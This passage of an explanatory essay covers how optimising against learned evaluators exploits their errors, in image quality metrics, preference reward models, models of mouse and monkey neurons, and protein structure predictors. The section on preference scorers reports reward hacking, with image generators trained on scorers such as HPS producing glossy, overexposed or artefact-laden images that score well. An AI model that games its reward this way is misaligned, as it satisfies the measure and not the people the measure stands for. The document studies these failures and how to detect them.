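VSI had the highest correlation with human ratings of any tested model on TID2013, yet images optimised for it had obvious ripples. LPIPS had one of the lowest correlations but was among the best optimisation targets. VSI, FSIM and GMSD rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes across an image, so a network can score well on them by adding false edges of the right sharpness. LPIPS and DISTS compare images using the features of a VGG network, which capture more about texture.

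Mean absolute error, the average difference between corresponding pixels, did better than many of the sophisticated models. It and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, were among the best for removing noise. MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than mean absolute error does, but it was not significantly better as a target on any of the four tasks.

The success of DISTS calls for some caution because the same four researchers designed it. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that the artefacts depend on the network, the starting point and the training method. Later, *JLD* (2026) proposed a distance based on a Jacobian, the same kind of matrix as J, and tested it by having ten people judge images on which quality measures disagreed. Its distance matched the majority in 24 of 28 decisions, compared with 14 of 26 for DISTS. Using cases of disagreement helps distinguish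 the measures sharply, but it doesn't show how often either is right on ordinary images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme mismatch in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built versions of DISTS on different networks and used each to train a program that enlarges images. A version based on a VGG16 with random weights came last in every ordinary test, but the program trained with it produced pictures with an average quality score of 58, compared with 54 for a trained ResNet-50 version and 42 for one based on CLIP.

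This advantage disappeared when the program also had to fool a second network that was learning to tell the program's pictures from real photographs. The trained versions then all scored about 62 and the random one 56. The second network evidently acted partly as an image prior. Zhang and colleagues measured quality with four other models rather than with people, so the exact figures depend on models that may have similar weaknesses.

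### Preference scorers and image generators

Developers now train image generators to raise their scores from preference models, which are called reward models when used this way. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million pairs of votes. Such a model gives each image a score r, chosen so that people prefer image A to image B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ again turns any number into a probability.

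A scorer can pass every test on existing images and still be badly wrong about the images that training produces. Suppose people's liking for a picture with colour saturation s is s − s²/2, which rises until s = 1 and then falls. If all the rated pictures have s between 0 and 1, a scorer that returns s ranks every pair correctly. A search for high scores will increase s beyond 1. At s = 3, the picture scores higher than any rated picture, but people's liking for it is −1.5, lower than for any of them.

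Real generators show something similar. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that training a generator to score well on HPS-v2.1 leads to glossy, overexposed pictures with similar faces and styles. When they added "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy picture, the picture's score fell. The scorer could therefore detect the lack of realism, but its scores didn't reflect this with ordinary prompts.

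In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that image generators produced duplicated limbs and distorted objects whichever scorer they were trained with. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair having one picture with such artefacts and one without. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. Two other quality scorers, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, did so in only 84 and 80 pairs, so training with them could even encourage artefacts.

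The effect of training on HPS depended on the generator. For a large version of Janus-Pro, GPT-4o's realism rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47, while its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65. Both ratings rose for a smaller version, which started with much lower ones. A flawed scorer may therefore still be useful while a generator is poor. Adding a scorer that detects artefacts raised the large version's realism rating to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic rating.

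*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest human test. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, the generator drew them, and the program kept the one with the highest score, for at most five rounds. This required no gradients or retraining of the generator. People then made 7,650 comparisons of the results without knowing how each image was made.

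| Scorer used to choose prompts | Accuracy on existing pairs | Preference rating of its images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | | 1016 |
| Q-Align | 61% | 922 |
| HPSv3 | 67.7% | 959 |
| New scorer, optimised for other people | 68.0% | 1038 |
| New scorer, optimised for the viewer | 68.0% | 1065 |

If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the original picture to the one optimised with HPSv3 about 58 per cent of the time, even though HPSv3 was the most accurate existing scorer tested. The new scorer was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than HPSv3 at predicting average preferences, though it was 2 points more accurate at predicting individual ones. Optimising with it improved the pictures, so accuracy on existing images gave almost no indication of which scorer would be safe to optimise. The new scorer had learned from pictures made by the same family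 of generators that the search used, which may explain much of its advantage.

Other quality measures can reveal some of these failures without human participants. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) reports that training image-enlarging programs on the scorer CLIP-IQA raised their CLIP-IQA scores but often worsened their results on most other measures. Developers also limit the search for high-scoring images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes subtracting a penalty for known ways of gaming the score. *Beyond Ground-Truth* (2026) builds restored images from a fixed set of learned components, which restricts the artefacts that can appear.

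Preference scorers may produce some unwanted results because they accurately copy people's preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four scorers, including PickScore and HPSv3, gave higher scores to more attractive faces, even with an empty prompt. CLIP, the basis for many such scorers, did not show this pattern, so the pattern probably came from the human votes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised content 2.7 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. Asking people which picture they prefer may not expose this kind of problem, because the voters' own preferences may have caused it.

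## Models of visual neurons and proteins, tested in the laboratory

Some learned evaluators predict a physical measurement, such as how fast a neuron will fire when an animal sees an image, or what shape a protein will fold into. Researchers can optimise an input for such a model, then make that input and measure the result. They can test even very unnatural inputs, because a monitor in front of a mouse can display any image and a laboratory can order a gene for almost any protein sequence. This kind of test isn't possible for a value network's scores on impossible game screens, because the game can't produce those screens.

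Testing an optimised input in the laboratory is a severe test of the model, because a search tends to pick out the model's errors. Suppose a million images would each make a neuron fire 10 times a second, and a model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest prediction will be about 20, but the image with that prediction will still make the neuron fire only 10 times a second. If an optimised input does what the model predicts, the model was right even though the search favoured inputs it would get wrong.

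A model of a neuron only approximates the neuron, so an image optimised on the model may not produce the predicted response in the neuron itself. This problem doesn't arise for a hidden unit in a classifier, because the network itself computes the unit's activation. Running the optimised image through the network again gives the same activation, and only the interpretation of the image remains uncertain.

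### Optimised images for mouse neurons

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with five awake mice and recorded from V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Show the mouse 5,000 photographs for half a second each, while a microscope records the activity of more than 2,000 neurons. Show another 100 photographs ten times each, to test the model and measure how reliable the responses are.
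2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, allowing for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running.
3. For each of 150 neurons, start with a random image and use gradient ascent with a regulariser to raise the predicted response.
4. Over the following days, find the same neurons again under the microscope and show the mouse the optimised images.

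Before the last step, the researchers gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, so an optimised image couldn't have an advantage just from being more vivid.

The optimised images for V1 neurons contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular specks and curved strokes. Textbooks since Hubel and Wiesel have instead described these neurons as responding most strongly to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Different random starts led to much the same image for a given neuron. The researchers compared these images with the best striped pattern for each neuron, with photographs, and with the best image according to a simpler model. That model adds up weighted pixel values, so its best image is a picture of its weights, as in the two-pixel example.

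| Comparison image | Neurons | Responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image under the simpler model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images did better in every comparison, so the model's predictions held up for images beyond the photographs it had learned from. The advantage over striped patterns is especially informative because it contradicts what most researchers would have predicted.

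The advantage over photographs is less certain. Those comparisons come from a single mouse, and the photographs came from a set of only 5,000. In the model, 0.04 per cent of them, or about two per neuron, produced more than three quarters of the optimised image's activation, so a larger set would probably have included photographs that activated the neurons more strongly. If the two kinds of image were equally effective, about four neurons in 150 would respond significantly more to the photograph by chance. Eleven did, so the photograph was probably better for a few neurons. The researchers had also chosen neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, and the method may do worse on the rest.

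The best cropped photographs often closely resembled the optimised images. This suggests that the odd corners and specks are common in natural scenes, though people don't usually notice them.

Walker and colleagues also tested whether an optimised image could predict a neuron's responses to other images. They used the optimised image and the picture of the simpler model's weights as templates, and scored other images by how well they matched each template pixel by pixel. The picture of the weights predicted the neuron's responses better, although the optimised image excited the neuron more. The image that most excites a neuron therefore doesn't necessarily best predict its other responses, at least when the comparison is this simple.

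*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses this procedure to study what can change in an image without weakening a neuron's response. Neurons in the layers studied tolerated more change than the neurons that send them signals.

### Controlling neurons in monkeys

*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a deep network to design images for monkey V4, a middle stage of visual processing. The images drove activity at the targeted recording sites above naturally occurring levels.

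They also tried to control many sites independently, including sites that respond to overlapping parts of the view. This is a harder test because some images could excite every site. Increasing activity at one site but not its neighbours requires the model to predict correctly how their responses differ. The researchers describe their control as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

A model can succeed at this without predicting the responses accurately. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, analysed V4 recordings from three monkeys that had seen ordinary objects pasted onto photographs and abstract patterns made by optimisation. They fitted a model based on ResNet-50 to the responses to the object images. For new object images, the correlation between predicted and real responses was above 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites.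 For the optimised patterns, it was above 0.6 at only 38 per cent of sites and below 0.4 at 40 per cent.

Noisier responses to the patterns don't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers fitted the model to the patterns instead, it predicted responses to them fairly well but predicted responses to the natural images very poorly. The combination of network features that predicts a neuron's responses to one kind of image evidently predicts its responses to the other poorly, which is similar to the differences between optimised and natural images inside InceptionV1.

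These results are compatible with successful control. Suppose the best photograph makes a neuron fire 12 times a second, and a model predicts 20 and 30 for two optimised images. If the true rates are 18 and 16, both images beat the photograph, even though the model ranked them in the wrong order and greatly overestimated the second. An experiment that only checks whether optimised images beat photographs would not detect these errors.

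Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks. Robust networks often predicted responses to the patterns better, but a network's accuracy on unusual photographs of objects did not indicate how well it predicted those responses.

Like Cammarata's team, some neuroscientists now look at what lowers a response as well as what raises it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) uses predictive models of V1 and V4 neurons in monkeys to make the most and least exciting image for each neuron. It also searches more than a million natural images for both extremes, compared with 5,000 in the mouse experiment.

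### Evolving images without a model

The search can also run on the neuron itself. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this in six monkeys, using neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Backpropagation cannot be run through a living brain, so they had no gradient to follow. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them.

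The candidates were codes for an image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used on artificial units. Each experiment began with 40 images of random grey textures. The monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes. The program kept the ten most effective codes and made 30 new ones by mixing and slightly altering codes from the previous round. Each experiment ran for up to 250 rounds and took one to three hours.

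The evolved images became significantly more effective in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments, and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the two did not differ significantly. The researchers could show only a limited number of natural images in a session, which made it easier for an evolved image to produce the strongest response. They tested the same method more strictly on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, where it usually found an image that activated a unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

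For one neuron, the search produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Searches on different days gave similar pictures. When the researchers later showed the monkey 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. At another site, the strongest response was to a photograph of a person who visited the animals every day in a protective mask and gown. The response was only about four spikes a second higher than the response to the evolved image, which somewhat resembled the photograph.

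The search scored every image by the neuron's actual response, so the result can't come from a predictive model's mistakes. But the search is slow, a neuron's responses may weaken during the session, and the generator limits what can appear. Once researchers have built a predictive model, a computer can try millions of images on it overnight.

Ponce and colleagues also found that neurons tended to respond more to new images that resembled the images evolved for them. They measured resemblance by comparing the internal features of AlexNet, another early classifier, rather than pixels. An optimised stimulus can therefore help predict a neuron's responses to ordinary images if the comparison uses suitable features.

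### The same neuron with two image generators

An evolved image reflects the generator as well as the neuron. Wang and Ponce (2026) separated these influences by running two searches at once on the same recording site, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*. One search used the earlier generator, DeePSim, which tends to produce textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. The researchers randomly mixed the images from the two searches, so changes in the monkey's attention or in the recording affected both equally.

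The table shows how often each search significantly raised the firing rate in 154 sessions with two monkeys.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A search that used only BigGAN would have found no images that excited V1 sites more, although such images existed for every site. A search may therefore fail because of its generator.

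In the late area, both searches reached similar firing rates with very different pictures. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The creature's neck had a similar curved edge. A viewer who saw only the second picture might call this a bird neuron. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". Much of the bird-like appearance probably came from BigGAN. When the researchers searched for codes to reproduce random photographs, BigGAN tended to produce object-like pictures whatever the photograph showed.

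As with neuron 4e:55, the site may respond to unrelated features or to something that both pictures contain. Wang and Ponce favour the second explanation. They estimated which parts of each picture drove the response and compared the resulting maps. The typical correlation was 0.13 between maps for the same site and 0.004 between maps for different sites.

That difference is statistically clear but small. On a general measure of similarity, pictures from the same site also scored 0.414 and pictures from different sites 0.397, with a spread of about 0.08 in each group. This explanation would predict weak similarity, because shared local features can be a minor part of two otherwise different pictures, but unrelated features could also produce it. Many recordings also picked up several neurons at once, which could mix unrelated responses even if each neuron had a single preference.

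The researchers also checked whether a search had reached a peak. They started from BigGAN's final image, changed its code in 10 to 20 directions and measured the neuron's response along each. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides. After searches that had greatly raised the firing rate, the response did so along 52 per cent of the directions that affected it, and rose or fell steadily along 12 per cent. After searches that had raised the firing rate less, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. The successful searches had therefore often come close to a local peak in the neuron's response, at least among the images BigGAN can make.

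### A predicted response in the human face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model of the human brain but did not test them on people. The model, Meta's TRIBE v2, predicts brain-scanner measurements at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex. It uses the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video.

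Their search raised the average prediction for one brain region and lowered the average for the rest of the cortex. They lowered the rest because maximising the prediction for one region alone tended to raise the predictions for many. They built the images from Fourier waves without an image generator, so any face in the result couldn't come from a generator that had learned to draw faces.

The images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained shapes like eyes, noses and jaws. Those for early visual areas showed small edges and swirls. Images for an area that detects motion showed streaks, although the search optimised only still images. Images for an area that responds to places showed parallel lines, which the researchers did not find recognisable as scenes.

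The model predicted a response of 0.339 in the face area for the optimised image, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a face. It predicted 0.039 for a drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. These responses were predicted rather than recorded, and the comparison uses only one photograph, so another portrait might have scored higher.

The effect would probably be smaller in a real brain, because the search selects for errors that raise the prediction, and the V4 results show how unreliable a brain model's predictions can become for optimised images. A colour version scored slightly higher, at 0.343, but Bladon and Bent found that this was partly because it added fine texture that exploited the model. They acknowledge that drawing conclusions about the brain would require showing the images to people or comparing them with real scans.

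The faces are better evidence about the model than about the brain, but even here the researchers' selection matters. They replaced one of the five face-area images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced. They also knew which region each image was for. A fairer test would ask people without that knowledge to pick out the face-area images from all the images.

### Designing proteins by making a predictor confident

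A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130 (Tatsumi-Koga and Koga, 2026, *Protein engineering*). Almost none of these would fold into a definite shape. A structure predictor is a network trained on natural proteins to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

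In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) borrowed DeepDream's idea of running a network in reverse and applied it to trRosetta, a protein structure predictor. For each pair of amino acids in a sequence, trRosetta estimates the probability of each possible distance between them. The researchers started with a random sequence, for which these estimates are vague, and changed the sequence until the estimates became sharp.

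Their score, D, adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and background probabilities over all pairs of amino acids. The background probabilities are averages over proteins in general.

Suppose there are only two distances, near and far, and the background is 50 per cent for each. A prediction of 60 per cent near and 40 per cent far contributes 0.02 to D, while one of 90 per cent near and 10 per cent far contributes 0.37. A prediction of 10 per cent near and 90 per cent far also contributes 0.37, so the score rises with confidence regardless of the predicted shape.

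At each step, the program replaces one randomly chosen amino acid and calculates D again. It keeps the change if D rises. If D falls by d, the program keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that gradually falls. For example, when d = 0.05, the program keeps the change 61 per cent of the time at T = 0.1 but only 0.7 per cent of the time at T = 0.01. Accepting some decreases in D early helps the search escape local peaks.

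From 2,000 random starts, the method produced 2,000 different sequences with sharp structure predictions, none closely related to a natural protein. The researchers made genes for 129 of them and put these into bacteria. Twenty-seven of the genes gave proteins that dissolved as single molecules or small clusters. All 27 proteins absorbed polarised light as expected from their predicted structures, and 21 stayed folded above 70 °C.

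The light test measures how much of a protein is coiled into helices and how much forms flat sheets, so proteins with many different shapes could pass it. The strongest evidence comes from three proteins whose full structures the researchers determined. The average distance between predicted and measured positions was 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms. For comparison, neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. In the third protein, each half matched its prediction much better than the whole did, so much of the error was in how the halves fitted together.

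Many of the other 102 proteins formed clumps, which made it impossible to tell whether they had folded correctly. The score measured confidence about the shape of a single chain, not whether the protein would dissolve. Anishchenko and colleagues suggest that the predictor had also learned features of the surfaces where natural proteins stick together, and that the search copied these onto proteins meant to stay separate. When they replaced water-repelling amino acids on the surface of some designs, several stopped clumping. The third solved structure came from one of these altered proteins.

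A physics-based simulation unconnected with the network's training agreed closely with the predicted shape for 82 of the 129 sequences. The simulation and the network therefore both indicated more successes than the laboratory tests, which found 27 well-behaved proteins.

### Sequences that fooled AlphaFold

AlphaFold2 predicts more accurately than its predecessors, but optimising against it directly worked worse. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022), Wicky, Milles and colleagues tried to design identical protein chains that would join into a ring. Their program gave AlphaFold2 several copies of a sequence, then changed the sequence to raise AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted ring.

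The researchers tested 150 designs that AlphaFold2 predicted confidently. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and none had both the expected number of chains and the expected response to polarised light. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which scored well with AlphaFold2 but had unrealistic physical properties. They compared these sequences to the unnatural images that activation maximisation produces from classifiers.

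The researchers kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. They then used a second network, ProteinMPNN, which takes the shape of a protein's backbone and generates a sequence that should fold into it. They generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. A few dozen checks give far fewer chances to exploit a predictor's errors than the hundreds of steps in the original search.

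| | Original sequences | Redesigned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced plenty of dissolved protein | Virtually none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the intended ring | Not reported | 50 |
| Number of chains confirmed by a further test | Not reported | At least 21 |

Of the 71 proteins that dissolved well, 67 responded to polarised light as expected. The researchers solved seven crystal structures, which typically differed from the predictions by only 0.6 ångströms.

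The search had therefore found shapes that real proteins can adopt, but mostly with sequences that couldn't produce them. The equivalent in an optimised image would be a realistic outline filled with texture that exploits the classifier. The redesign plays a similar role to an image prior, and the laboratory results depend partly on it. The crystals confirm the predicted shapes, but they don't show that AlphaFold2's predictions were correct for the sequences the search originally found.

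Wicky and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem on a computer. RoseTTAFold2, a separately trained predictor, gave low-confidence predictions for most of the original sequences but successfully predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned ones. The low-confidence predictions matched the failures in the laboratory. Researchers who study classifiers also check whether a second model recognises an optimised image, but they seldom have a physical result to compare with the second model's output.

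The earlier experiment had some success without any redesign, but the two groups designed different things and used different scores. Either could explain the difference in results, so the earlier success doesn't mean that trRosetta is harder to fool.

*Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes* (2026) combines these safeguards to design small proteins that hold a fragment of a malaria protein in a chosen shape. The researchers ran 167 searches of 600 gradient steps each through RoseTTAFold and filtered the results to 46 designs, partly by AlphaFold's confidence. They then chose 19 by hand and redesigned the sequences with ProteinMPNN.

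*Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* (2023) reports that 74 per cent of roughly 28,000 designs passed computer checks for folding, compared with 0.39 per cent for an older method on a simpler problem. Its crystal structures agreed closely with the designs. But proteins that pass computer checks often fail to dissolve in water, as the first 129 proteins showed.

### Real optima and readable ones

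An optimised input that passes a laboratory test has the physical property the model predicted, which the forced-choice experiments could not establish. The test doesn't depend on anyone recognising the input. The specks and checkerboards that excite mouse neurons mean little to a viewer, and a string of 100 amino acids means even less. By contrast, people can see a face in the TRIBE v2 images, but nobody has measured the images' effect.

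The protein tests are stricter than the neuron tests. An optimised image passes if it excites the neuron more than other images do, even if the model is badly wrong about how much more. With a crystal structure, researchers can compare the whole predicted shape with the real one, but only for proteins that dissolve and form crystals, which may also be the ones the model predicted best.

A real optimum can still give a false impression of ordinary cases. The first 2,000 designed proteins had regular helices and sheets and lacked the long loops and other irregularities of natural proteins, although the predictor had learned only from natural ones. Someone who had seen only these designs would expect natural proteins to be much more regular than they are, even if every design folded exactly as predicted.
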